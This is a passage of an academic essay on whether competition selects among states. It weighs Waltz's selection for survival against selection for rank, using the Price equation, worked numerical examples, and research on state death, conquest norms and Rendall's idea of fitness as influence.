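Waltz describes two different kinds of selection in *Theory of International Politics*. The first is selection by elimination (p. 77), in which firms that fail to keep up lose customers, then profits, and eventually go bankrupt. The second is selection for rank (p. 92), where he explains that by "structure selects" he means that those who follow successful practices "more often rise to the top and are likelier to stay there". The losers may survive indefinitely, but they no longer matter very much.

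He had good reason to make the change, because he knew states disappear much less often than firms do. If selection worked only by elimination, Penrose's objection would apply more strongly to states than to the firms she wrote about. Rendall considers the move to rank a good reply, but points out that it changes the meaning of fitness from a tendency to survive to a tendency to reach the top and stay there.

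Those tendencies can favour different conduct. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all lost their rank as great powers but still exist, while some stronger states have collapsed. Staying out of other countries' wars might help a state survive longer but prevent it from ever becoming a leading power. Evidence that a trait helps states survive is therefore not evidence that competition will make it common among great powers, or vice versa.

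The standard also affects how we should count units. Each counts once if we care about survival, but should be weighted by size or influence if we care about rank. Rendall remarks that corner shops outnumber Walmarts, but that giants define a market with few large sellers. The practices of such a market can change completely without any bankruptcies if customers move from one giant to another.

Losing rank is also less final than elimination. A firm that falls from first to fifth can still copy the leader, wait for the leader to blunder or recover with a better product. Even when a firm is eliminated, its traits can survive, because a company that buys another sometimes adopts the methods of the company it bought.

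Waltz saves his argument by narrowing it from which states survive to which states rank highest. It now explains why leading powers have certain traits but explains little about small states such as Nauru.

### Separating selection from change within units

Suppose the average firm in an industry has become less cautious. The cautious firms may have lost ground to the others, or the firms may all have become less cautious, or both. George Price, an American scientist working on evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects.

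In words, the change in the average trait is the sum of two parts. The first is selection, which depends on whether units with more of the trait grow faster or slower than the rest. The second is change within units, weighted by each unit's final size.

For the version in symbols, let z be a unit's trait at the start and w its growth factor, which is 2 for a unit that doubles in size and 0 for one that disappears. Z and W are the averages of z and w, with each unit weighted by its size at the start, and Δ means the change over the period. Then

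ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if units with more of the trait tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. E is an average, weighted the same way as Z and W.

Suppose two groups of firms start out equal in size. One spends 20% of its effort on caution and the other 10%. Over some period, the more cautious group doubles in size, the other triples, and both cut back on caution.

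| | Cautious group | Less cautious group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the industry at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Effort spent on caution at the start | 20% | 10% |
| Growth factor | 2 | 3 |
| Share of the industry at the end | 40% | 60% |
| Effort spent on caution at the end | 16% | 9% |

The weighted average falls by 3.2 percentage points, from 15% to 11.8% (40% of 16% plus 60% of 9%).

If neither group had cut back, the average would have ended at 40% of 20 plus 60% of 10, or 14%, so selection accounts for 1.0 of the 3.2 points. The equation gives the same answer, since the covariance of −2.5 divided by the average growth factor of 2.5 is −1.0. Change within firms accounts for the other 2.2 points. The cautious group cut 4 points and makes up 40% of the industry at the end, which contributes 1.6. The other group cut 1 point and makes up 60%, which contributes 0.6.

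No firm in this example closed or even shrank, so all of the selection was for rank. More than two-thirds of the decline in caution happened inside firms. An observer who saw only the two averages and attributed the entire decline to selection would have overstated its effect more than threefold.

Price's equation holds for any set of numbers, so it cannot identify causes. The selection part would still be 1.0 if the less cautious firms grew faster only because they happened to be in a richer country. The equation also doesn't explain why firms cut back. They may have been copying a successful rival or responding to a new law that made some precautions unnecessary. If they cut back for fear of falling behind, competition also caused part of the 2.2 points. The selection part therefore measures only the effect competition has by making some firms grow faster than others.

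This form of the equation also covers the same set of units from beginning to end. A unit that disappears can stay in the calculation with a growth factor of zero, but new firms have no place in it. Studying an industry with many new firms therefore requires an extra term for their effect on the average.

### How fast one trait displaces another

Selection may be real and still too slow to matter. A simple formula gives its speed when units come in two kinds, carriers of a trait and everyone else. Let x be the carriers' share of the total, and let s, the selection rate, be the yearly difference in logarithmic growth between the two kinds. If s is 0.1, the carriers gain about 10% a year on the others. Then

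dx/dt = s x (1 − x)

The left-hand side is how fast the carriers' share is changing. The factor x (1 − x) is small when almost no units or almost all units have the trait, and largest when half do. A useful trait therefore spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few units lack it.

The ratio of the carriers' size to the non-carriers' grows at the constant rate s, so we can calculate how long displacement takes. For the carriers to go from 10% of the total to 90%, this ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so this takes about 4.4/s years, which is 4,400 years if s is 0.001, 44 if s is 0.1 and 4.4 if s is 1.

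Historians often date the modern system of states from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. If 10% of that system had started with a trait whose s was 0.001, the trait's share today would be only about 14%. Weapons, trade and forms of government have changed so much since 1648 that the trait's advantage is unlikely to have lasted long enough to spread it much further. With an s of 1, the same trait could go from 10% to 90% in about 4.4 years. In the invented industry, s would be about 0.4 if the period were one year, and the less cautious kind of firm would need about 11 years to make the same gain.

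These figures assume that s stays constant and that there are enough units for luck to average out. Among five or six great powers, one badly timed war can outweigh a small advantage built up over a century.

Only differences in survival or growth that go with the trait count towards s. Suppose that a tenth of all firms close every year, that cautious and incautious firms are equally likely to close, and that the survivors of both kinds grow equally fast. Then s is zero, and caution will be as common in fifty years as it is now. Now suppose that only 3% of cautious firms and 1% of incautious firms close each year, again with equal growth among survivors. Then s is about 0.02 in favour of the incautious firms, which would go from 10% to 90% of the industry in roughly 215 years. A high closure rate alone therefore doesn't show that a trait is being selected against, and s can be large even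 if no firm ever closes, provided that customers quickly leave one kind of firm for the other.

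## How often states die, and whether the unfit die first

Waltz conceded in 1979 that the death rate among states is "remarkably low". He asked which were likelier to be around in a hundred years: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He wrote that he would bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda. Nearly half of that time has passed, and the bet is still undecided. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and an American company bought Massey-Ferguson in 1994.

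Selection by elimination works only if a fair number of states die and most of those are states that handle competition badly. Until the 2000s, political scientists had little systematic evidence on either point.

### Counting dead states

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) examines how often states die and why. It defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. If an occupying power takes over a country's diplomacy, that country can count as dead even if it keeps its name and borders. A revolution that replaces the entire government does not count as a state death. Fazal started with the Correlates of War list of states, a standard dataset in research on war. To be on that list before 1920, a country needed at least half a million people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France.

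Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of students' notes on the article, reports 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 1992. Thirty-five were violent, through conquest or long occupation, and the rest resulted from mergers and break-ups.

Other figures seem to contradict this total, mostly because they are shares of different groups of states. Fazal points out in her later book, *State Death*, that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. The Correlates of War list had only 23 members that year. Prussia and Sardinia absorbed nine of them, all German or Italian, by 1871, and a tenth, Austria, broke up in 1918. Most of the 202 states were formed after 1945, when conquest had become rare, so a much smaller share of the 202 has died. Some writers give the total as 206, probably because Fazal revised the list of states for her book.

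Fazal (2022) also writes in *The Return of Conquest?* that about a quarter of all states died violently between 1816 and 1945. The similarity to 50 out of 202 is a coincidence, because Fazal's figure excludes peaceful deaths and all deaths after 1945. She adds that a state disappeared every three years on average in that period, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. With around 65 states, each had about a 0.5% risk of disappearing per year.

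Many of the states that died were later restored. Poland regained independence after 123 years, and most of the countries that Germany overran in the Second World War regained theirs within six. By Fazal's count, about half of violent state deaths were later reversed. Jason Sharman, whose work on micro-states led him to doubt that competition makes states alike, counts only the 15 conquered states that were never restored. By his estimate, a state's chance of being permanently eliminated by conquest is below one in a thousand a year. David Lake and Angela O'Mahony, who studied how the average size of states has changed since the early nineteenth century, counted 29 deaths.

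If one in a thousand states without some useful trait died each year, and states with it never died, the trait would take about 4,400 years to spread from 10% of states to 90%. At the higher death rate of 1816–1945, it would take about 880 years.

### Which states died

Even slow selection could favour the fit, so it matters which states died. Fazal used event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates how a state's features raise or lower its risk of dying in a given year. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. According to Knowt's notes, their risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states.

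Her explanation is that neither rival can trust the other. Each might be content to leave the buffer independent but fears that the other will seize it and gain an advantage. Promises do little to ease this fear, because either rival could break them at any time. So one of them seizes the buffer first, or they divide it between them.

Military strength and alliances, by contrast, did little to predict whether a state survived. Fazal calls the relationship between power and survival "tenuous", and according to Knowt, neither military strength nor alliances had a statistically detectable effect on the risk of violent death.

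Poland shows how a state can die while doing much of what a realist would advise. After Russia, Prussia and Austria took parts of its territory in 1772, Polish reformers reorganized the government. In 1790 they made an alliance with Prussia, and in 1791 they adopted a constitution that abolished the right of any single member of parliament to block a law. Russia, which preferred a weak neighbour, invaded the next year. Prussia refused to help Poland and then joined Russia in taking more land, and by 1795 Poland had no territory left.

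This is awkward for Waltz, though less than it first appears. His theory predicts trouble for states that respond badly to their situation, not death for weak states, and a weak government may understand its situation very well. Alliances are a better measure of conduct, but governments tend to look for allies when they are already in danger. If allied states faced greater threats to begin with, comparing them with unallied states would understate how much their alliances protected them.

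The deaths are also not fully independent of one another. Two unifications caused most of the losses among the states of 1816, and Hitler's wars caused many of the deaths in the twentieth century. With so few separate episodes, the statistics could have missed a moderate effect of strength. Still, a null result is not evidence that fitness helped states survive, which a theory of selection needs.

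Brandon Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, built on Fazal's result by looking for other causes of state death in geography and territory. Douglas Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, then tested such explanations on a much larger population. He counts as a state any state-like organization that controls a populated territory, whether or not other governments recognize it. According to Gleditsch's note on the book, this includes cases such as Somaliland, and the data on these "territorial contenders" go back to 1810. Lemke found strong support for the claim that being a buffer is dangerous, but none for the claim that territorial disagreements make death more likely. He also found that state strength is unrelated to death and that states which win conflicts do not live longer. The idea that the strong survive therefore finds no support in the larger population either,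 so Fazal's result can't be dismissed as a product of too few cases.

### Polities that nobody recognized

The Correlates of War list left out most of the polities that Europeans conquered in the nineteenth century because it depended on British and French diplomats. A 2025 book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, reviewed in Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, uses a different standard and counts about 219 states in 1820. The two counts converge only around the First World War, when colonization was at its height. Many states that disappeared were therefore never included in the usual statistics.

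David Strang (1991) asked whether European recognition affected a polity's fate. He classified polities outside Europe from the fifteenth century to the 1980s as sovereign, dependent or unrecognized, and traced how they moved between these categories. Recognized states seldom lost their sovereignty, while colonizers regularly took over unrecognized ones. Fazal describes how this worked in India. Britain signed treaties with states from Sindh to Nagpur, and many Indian leaders took the treaties as recognition. But Britain never set up diplomatic missions there, and this was often a prelude to invasion.

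Belonging to the group of recognized states seems to have protected members from one another. Strength alone does not easily explain why Europeans recognized and spared so many small states in Europe and Latin America while absorbing larger ones in Asia. Recognition did partly follow strength in Ethiopia, as a realist might expect. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and afterwards received envoys from several European powers.

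When these states were absorbed, institutions such as a tax system or a court could survive. Griffiths (2025) notes that colonial regimes sometimes governed through institutions they had taken over from nineteenth-century rulers. A firm's methods can survive a takeover in the same way.

### Wendt's criticism

Wendt accepts that natural selection once mattered greatly among political units. He cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. People tend to favour members of their own group. Wendt argues that before institutions existed to restrain them, groups that happened to be aggressive and selfish would have prospered at the expense of the rest, making the whole system aggressive and selfish too. He considers this the best realist explanation of how self-help began.

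But he thinks natural selection matters only marginally today. Drawing on Timothy McKeown, he argues, as Penrose did about firms, that survival is too easy for selection to work well, which leaves a lot of "slack" in the modern system. Small powers have flourished since 1648 alongside much stronger neighbours. Germany and Japan did what amounted to committing suicide and were then "reincarnated". When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition from all over the world drove it out, although most members had no selfish stake in Kuwait.

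States may die rarely because they are physically harder to kill than people. Wendt partly agrees, but objects that this can't explain why weak states survive among strong ones, or why modern states survive so much more often than earlier ones did. He credits sovereignty, an institution through which states recognize one another's right to exist and therefore limit their aggression.

Wendt's starting date is too early. The Holy Roman Empire had some 300 territories on the eve of the French Revolution, and the German Confederation that replaced it in 1815 had 39 members. Fazal's rate of one state death every three years also comes from well within the period that Wendt describes as safe. The German case fits his explanation better than his dates, because the small territories had lived under imperial law and imperial courts, and most of them disappeared when Napoleon broke that order.

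The example of Germany and Japan is also weaker evidence than Wendt suggests. Both survived as states, but with new constitutions and much smaller military ambitions. If we count regimes instead, the war eliminated two very aggressive ones, which looks like selection against recklessness.

### Does the threat of death do the work?

Realists can reasonably argue that a low death rate doesn't show that states face little pressure. Few states may die because most of them see the danger and strengthen themselves in time, just as a dangerous mountain road may have few accidents because drivers slow down for the bends.

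The decline of conquest after 1945 provides a rough test. If fear had been keeping states fit, those that no longer feared conquest should have neglected what protected them. Fazal cites work by Boaz Atzili that supports this. Fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from worrying about invasion, and Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend Zaire. The case supports the idea that external danger pushes governments to build capable states, though imperfectly, because Zaire was new and poor and had never had a strong army to neglect.

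This defence concedes a lot, however, because if states survive by adapting, adaptation accounts for most of the order in the system and selection only eliminates the few that fail to adapt. The defence also requires states to be good at drawing lessons, and they often fall short of the conditions for learning. Adaptation must also lower the risk of death. Poland's adaptation did not lower its risk, and may have hastened its death by alarming Russia.

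### Rank changes faster than membership

Waltz's other defence was that structure selects for rank, which makes selection much faster. Angus Maddison's estimates put the British and American economies at about the same size in 1870, but by 1913 the American economy was about 2.3 times as large. The difference in growth was about 2 percentage points a year, roughly twenty times the rate at which conquest permanently removes states. A trait with that advantage could become dominant in about two centuries.

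Differences in growth like this one are common, so the low death rate does not refute the argument about rank. The main difficulty is that luck could explain which states rose, since Waltz's own list has only about a dozen great powers since 1700. Not all of the difference in growth came from how well governments handled foreign rivals, either. The United States also gained from immigration and from a large, thinly defended continent. Growth of this kind can change which practices prevail among leading powers, but it is weak evidence that international competition selected them.

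### War and the number of states in China and Europe

Perhaps selection was severe in the past and left behind states that were already fit. Ancient China is a dramatic example. It had about 150 states in the eighth century BC, by rough counts. War reduced them to a handful of large kingdoms, and between 230 and 221 BC the kingdom of Qin conquered its last six rivals and founded an empire.

Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both began with many competing states. In China, Qin conquered all the others, but no European state did the same. Hui attributes much of the difference to how rulers raised their armies. Chinese rulers introduced conscription, direct taxes and promotion by merit, which made their states stronger the more they fought. European rulers more often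 hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold public offices, which brought in soldiers quickly but left the state in debt and with officials it could not dismiss. Qin also worked hard to divide its enemies, including by bribing their ministers.

Both regions in Hui's comparison were anarchic, but only one ended in empire, so it is hard to argue that anarchy alone determines how harsh selection among states is. Hui has only one case of each outcome, however, and can't rule out other causes such as geography.

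The evidence on Europe is more contested. Charles Tilly estimated that it had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he surveyed a thousand years of history and concluded that national states replaced city-states, leagues and empires mainly because of war. Rulers needed money to pay for armies and officials to collect it. Those who could draw on both rich towns and a large rural population eventually fielded armies that others could not match, and the others had to reorganize or be absorbed.

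Hendrik Spruyt's *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) compares the French kingdom with the Italian city-states and the Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading towns. Spruyt doubts that military superiority explains why sovereign states prevailed, since the League had defeated the king of Denmark and Venice kept its independence until 1797. In his account, sovereign rulers were better at standardizing coinage and measures and could commit their whole territory to a treaty, while the League struggled to make its towns keep agreements. Other rulers preferred partners who could keep their commitments, so selection worked partly through whom states chose to deal with.

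Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017) challenges the belief that small states were losing to larger ones. Abramson assembled the borders of every European state from 1100 to 1790 and found that small states continued to thrive long after changes in warfare should have doomed them. He argues that they lasted because rich towns could afford to remain independent. To check that towns caused small states and not the reverse, he used chance variations in climate that allowed some places to support more people than others. He found that small independent states formed where these variations favoured towns.

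Lars-Erik Cederman and three colleagues replied in *War Did Make States* (2023). They matched maps of European borders from 1490 to 1790 with records of wars to test whether states gained territory by fighting. They found that war played a crucial part in expansion for the system as a whole, for individual states and between pairs of states. Growth through war also predicted further growth.

Abramson and the Cederman team disagree less than their titles suggest. Abramson's main result is about how many small states survived, so Monaco counts as much as France. Cederman and his colleagues ask which states grew. In Europe before 1790, a few states seem to have grown much larger through war while hundreds of small ones survived. War created a hierarchy of states well before it eliminated most of the small ones. Both data series end just before Napoleon reorganized Germany.

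Rough calculations from these counts give the average speed at which political units disappeared, after subtracting new ones:

| Population | Units at the start | Units at the end | Net loss a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World, 1000 BC to the 1990s (Carneiro, cited by Wendt) | 600,000 | 200 | 0.3% |
| China, 770 to 221 BC | 150 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Europe, 1500 to 1900 (Tilly) | 500 | 25 | 0.7% |
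| World, 1820 to 1914 (Butcher and Griffiths) | 219 | about 50 | 1.6% |

The starting figures are uncertain, and the losses include marriages between ruling families and voluntary unions as well as conquests. Even so, selection by elimination was evidently several times stronger in some periods than Sharman's figure implies for states since 1816. The table also shows that a low rate can have a large effect over a very long time, since Carneiro's 3,000-fold reduction needed an average loss of only 0.3% a year.

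States died fastest in the age of colonization, not in ancient China. The losses were among societies that had until recently been outside the European system. European armies had better weapons by then, so fitness in a broad sense surely mattered. But this was mostly a contest between two groups of states, and recognition determined which group a state belonged to. We can therefore learn less from it about how competition affected states within either group.

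### Is the restraint on conquest weakening?

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. The risk fell to about 6% of its earlier level, according to Knowt's notes on Fazal's article. One exception was North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, although the United States did not change either country's borders.

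Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against territorial conquest. The United States had finished its expansion by the early twentieth century, and after the Second World War it helped write the norm into the United Nations Charter. Newly independent countries put similar commitments into the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. Some states comply because they have no territorial ambitions, some because they fear punishment, and others because conquest has become unthinkable to them. Fazal also acknowledges other causes, including nuclear weapons and trade, which lets a country get foreign resources without seizing them.

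Dan Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm against taking territory explains most of the decline in conquest. Using a more complete list of attempted conquests, he found that attempts to take entire states had become rare but attempts to take parts of them remained common. Before 1945, a government often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, governments have more often seized a small piece of land with few inhabitants and no garrison, hoping that the owner won't fight for it. If the norm were the main restraint, these small seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that governments are avoiding war. His 2026 book *Taking Territory* makes the same case, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

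Joseph O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, likewise finds that a territorial norm does not adequately explain the decline of conquest. He points out that formal declarations of war and peace treaties have also declined, and that other states often refuse to recognize the results of a seizure. Which of these explanations is right hardly matters for a state's survival while conquest remains rare, but it affects how long conquest will remain rare, because governments can abandon a norm faster than they can make a major war less damaging.

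Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the most severe test of the norm against conquest in decades. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, calls the norm a crumbling pillar of international order. In the opening of her essay, carried in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she describes the invasion as an outlier because Russia tried to capture a whole country. She warns that other powers may be tempted by conquest if Russia keeps part of Ukraine, especially if other states recognize the transfer. Three years earlier, she had argued that accepting a limited conquest could do more lasting harm than rejecting a large one.

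Opposition to conquest shows signs of softening. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that the initial outrage has faded, and that many countries accuse the United States of a double standard because it invaded Iraq. Donald Trump's remarks about acquiring Greenland and Canada have further damaged confidence in American opposition to conquest. That damage is serious if American security commitments have upheld the ban, as Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* argues. States have always applied the prohibition on force selectively, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which still credits the legal order with remarkable success in delegitimizing conquest.

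Kenneth Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, gives reasons to expect less upheaval. He examined pairs of neighbouring states and estimated that 80% have never had a territorial dispute or settled their latest one at least twenty years ago. Only 7%, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute involving military force or threats within the past two decades. New disputes become very rare after twenty years without one, because people on both sides come to rely on knowing whose laws and police apply where. Regions can also insulate themselves from trouble elsewhere. During the Second World War, no Latin American state disputed a border it had previously settled.

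Schultz still sees a danger in large states with open-ended ambitions, since one conquest can provide the means for another. He also cites a survey experiment in which Chinese respondents were more likely to consider force against Taiwan morally justified if they had just been prompted to think about Ukraine. On present evidence, a rise in attacks on already disputed territory is more likely than a general return to nineteenth-century conquest.

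If conquest became more common, more states would die, but their deaths would not necessarily track fitness any more closely. Fazal expects states that border great powers to face the greatest danger. Moldova would then be in more danger than Portugal, however well either is governed.

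## Which traits international competition rewards

Even if competition selects among states effectively, it might not reward prudence. Waltz expected moderate states to do best because states that seek too much power would provoke coalitions against them. Yet Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions. Either competition had failed to eliminate recklessness among the leading powers, or recklessness had helped these states become leading powers.

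### Mearsheimer's objection

John Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, argues that such cases undermine Waltz's theory on its own terms. Mearsheimer is also a realist, best known for holding that great powers often have sound security reasons to expand. He points out that if every government acted sensibly, Waltz's world would be fairly peaceful. No state would bid for domination, because the others would stop it, and starting a war would rarely benefit the state that did it. The theory allows for serious conflict mainly because Waltz accepts that governments often blunder, usually for domestic reasons. Waltz did not expect them to improve, and remarked at a 2008 conference that "state learning is not impressive".

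Waltz accepted that his theory could not explain the conduct of particular governments, but claimed that it could explain international outcomes. Mearsheimer replies that outcomes largely result from the combined actions of great powers. For example, balancing, in which threatened states arm or ally against a rising power, requires governments to recognize the threat, accept the sacrifices and trust one another. No state balanced effectively against Prussia during its three wars between 1864 and 1871. In the 1930s Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to combine in time to stop Hitler from conquering much of Europe. A coalition eventually defeated him, but Mearsheimer thinks the result could have been different if Germany had not invaded the Soviet Union.

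Mearsheimer makes the same argument about Waltz's claim that a system with several great powers is more prone to war than one with two. Europe had several great powers throughout the century after 1815, but they fought only four wars with one another, none nearly as deadly as the world wars. By Waltz's own standards, German leaders acted foolishly in 1914 and 1939. If wiser leaders in the same position would have kept the peace, German domestic politics explains these wars better than the number of great powers does.

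Reckless states also change what is prudent for other states. A careful government that can't count on deterring its enemies or on its allies' help has good reason to become much stronger than it would otherwise need to be. It may even have reason to attack first. Mearsheimer suggests that a preventive war against Germany in 1936 would have been better than waiting. But such measures also alarm the reckless state, which may respond more aggressively still. A few reckless states may therefore make restraint dangerous where it would otherwise be an advantage.

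Mearsheimer concludes that Waltz's theory may be most useful as advice to governments. He compares it to Adam Smith's case for free trade, in which Smith advised governments to do the opposite of what most of them were doing.

### Waltz's answer

Waltz had answered part of this objection in advance. In his 1996 reply to Elman, he wrote that his theory would do poorly as a theory of foreign policy. He argued that a theory isolates a few causes, while an analysis of a particular decision has to include whatever mattered, including domestic politics. He added that economists do well with separate theories of firms and markets. Many of his successors ignored this warning. Jackson, in *Analyticism*, lists scholars who added leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and other factors to Waltz's theory so that it would predict what particular states do.

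Waltz is right that one can predict how a population will behave without predicting what each member will do, as Alchian did for an industry facing higher wages. Similarly, balancing requires only that enough states act sensibly, and Mearsheimer concedes in a note that Waltz's theory should be able to predict what those states will do.

But there are few great powers, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out than those of the many firms in an industry. If Britain had made peace with Germany in 1940, that one decision could have settled who dominated Europe. So Waltz can separate outcomes from states' conduct only when he describes patterns over long periods, and even then his argument requires that reckless states usually lose their position. Mann, in *Explaining the Irrationality of War*, says that in Waltz's theory rationality lies with the "hidden hand of the system", not with individual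 states. If the system often rewards states that gamble, it does not make up for their governments' lack of prudence.

### Survival is easy, staying on top is hard

Rendall argues that international competition does often reward them. He keeps Waltz's idea of selection but thinks Waltz was wrong about what it selects for. States as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive, so survival evidently doesn't require any particular foreign policy. Remaining a great power is much harder. Since Waltz wanted to explain how great powers shape international politics, Rendall thinks Waltz should have asked which traits let states become and remain great powers.

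Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. He uses influence rather than power because a state can leave its power unused, as the United States largely did between the world wars. Influence also includes unintended effects and the effects a state has when others copy it. A state can gain influence without seeking it. Rendall borrows an example from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who imagined a seventh-century Arab explaining that he fought because God and the Prophet willed it. Faith can motivate conquests that enlarge an empire, just as calculation can.

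A state's influence depends partly on resources such as coal and steel, and partly on institutions that can mobilize them. It also depends on what the state wants, which Rendall considers the most important factor in risk-taking. In the 1930s extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan exert more influence than their resources alone would have given them, while the United States exerted less than its resources would have allowed.

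He mainly contrasts Sweden with Prussia. Sweden dropped out of great-power competition after the seventeenth century and enjoyed three centuries of relative peace. Prussia became a great power through war, formed the core of a united Germany, made two bids to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned. A government would copy Sweden if it wanted safety and Prussia if it wanted influence. The chief of the German general staff evidently wasn't thinking mainly of his people's safety during the Moroccan crisis of 1911, when he complained that if Germany backed down, they could "make money without interference and develop into ninnies".

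The contrast is less neat than Rendall makes it, because Sweden's history is evidence that expansion can make a state a great power and can also bring it down. Sweden became a great power by expanding, and lost that rank after its king, Charles XII, marched into Russia and lost his army at Poltava in 1709. It also lost Finland to Russia a century later.

### Why gamblers end up at the top

Rendall compares international politics to a casino. Most people who bet heavily lose, but nobody reaches the top table without doing so.

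Suppose 200 states each start with a size of 1. Half play safe and grow to 1.5. The other half gamble, and ten of them grow to 5 while ninety shrink to 0.5. The ten largest states are now all gamblers, although the gamblers' average size is only 0.95. An observer who studied only the largest states would wrongly conclude that gambling helps states grow.

Whether gambling also raises expected influence depends on how influence grows with size. If influence is proportional to size, the safe states have more on average, 1.5 against 0.95. If a state twice as large has four times the influence, the gamblers have more, about 2.7 against 2.25. Rendall's argument requires something like this steeper relationship, and he seems to assume one, since he says states like Russia do more to shape international relations than all others combined.

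A strategy that gets a state to the top also may not keep it there. If the ten winners gamble again at the same odds, we should expect nine of them to shrink by half. Rendall accepts that a trait can raise influence in the short run and reduce it later. Extreme nationalism first strengthened Germany and Japan and then united other powers against them. He suggests that offensive realists, who stress the gains from expansion, and defensive realists, who stress the backlash, may each be right over a different time span.

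### Is fitness as influence a circular idea?

The claim that fit states become influential seems empty if influential states count as fit. Rendall replies, as he does with the gazelles, that fitness is a propensity and that luck can hide it. Critics also say that a state can be influential only in relation to some particular state. Rendall answers that a baseball team may regularly beat a second team, lose to a third and still have the best chance of winning the most games in a season. Different traits can make different states fit, so researchers still have to find out which traits made each state fit. They can also derive predictions and then test them, for example that leading states will care more about gaining on their rivals than about their total gains.

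This answers the charge of circularity, but counting unintended effects creates another difficulty. A disastrous war can change the world as much as a successful one, so aggressive states will score highly on influence almost regardless of how well they do. Rendall wrote in 2022 that invading Ukraine had increased Russia's expected influence in the short term. The invasion also led Finland and Sweden to join NATO, and by his definition that would count as Russian influence even though Moscow wanted the opposite. It would be easier to test whether expansionist states are more likely to reach the top rank and stay there.

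### Competition between leaders and between states

If competition among great powers rewards influence, more states should join an aggressor in return for a share of the spoils. Rendall argues that they often oppose it instead because leaders also compete with one another within states, and what helps a leader at home can hurt the state abroad.

The idea of multilevel selection comes from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, many biologists explained altruism by its benefit to the group. Critics objected that selfish members of an altruistic group would have more offspring than the altruists and eventually replace them. Biologists who defend multilevel selection reply that selection works both within groups and between them, and that either can be stronger. A firm, for example, does better if its employees work long hours for little pay and never leave for a rival, but each employee may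 do better by putting their own interests first.

Waltz pays little attention to this conflict of interests. He dismissed fears about new nuclear states partly because he thought "hardy political survivors" such as Saddam Hussein would not commit suicide by using the bomb. Rendall objects that if keeping support at home requires risky policies, a political survivor will adopt them or be replaced by someone who does. A leader can also put his own safety first in wartime. In Thucydides' account of the Athenian expedition to Sicily, the general Nicias kept his army there partly because he would rather die fighting than return home to an unjust death sentence.

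Price's equation can include both contests, counting differences in growth between states as selection and shifts of power inside each state as change within units. Suppose two states begin with equal influence, and expansionists hold 60% of the political power in one and 40% in the other. If the more expansionist state's influence grows by 20% while the other's stays the same, the expansionists' average share of power, weighted by state influence, rises from 50% to 50.9%. If expansionists also lose ten percentage points in each state, the average ends up at 40.9%. Competition between the states then raises the average by 0.9 points, while politics inside them lowers it by ten, about eleven times as much.

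Competition within states also tends to be faster than competition between them. The ranking of the great powers usually takes decades to change, but an election or a coup can replace a government overnight. Rendall quotes a prediction from a study of firms that employees will serve their firm more faithfully the more frequent and severe the competition among firms is. If the same holds for states, domestic politics should often prevail over international pressure.

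### Nationalism and democracy

Rendall's best example is nationalism. Before the French Revolution, European monarchs ruled by dynastic right, and the idea that a state belonged to its nation threatened their position. The revolutionary and Napoleonic wars showed how much stronger nationalism could make an army, but monarchs remained wary of it. In 1813 the king of Prussia appealed to his people to rise against Napoleon, yet six years later he joined other German rulers in suppressing nationalist student associations. Supporters of nationalism were a danger to the king even though it would have strengthened the state.

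By the late nineteenth century, liberalism had spread and governments had learned to use national feeling for their own purposes. Nationalism still strengthened states abroad, and politicians could now also gain at home by promoting it, so it spread widely. Rendall thinks this contributed to the two world wars. His account explains why states delayed copying a proven military advantage, which is hard to explain by competition between states alone. But other things were changing at the same time, including schooling, railways and conscription, so the sequence of events can't show how much the change in leaders' incentives contributed to the spread of nationalism.

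Rendall argues that democracy has since separated the two contests again. Most people care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, and wars take voters' taxes and lives. Voters therefore tend to reward leaders who protect them and punish those who start wars that bring heavy losses. Rendall thinks democracies are productive enough to keep up with more ambitious dictatorships despite this restraint, and he supports this with evidence that worker-managed firms can survive without maximizing profit. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union competed harder but had a smaller economy.

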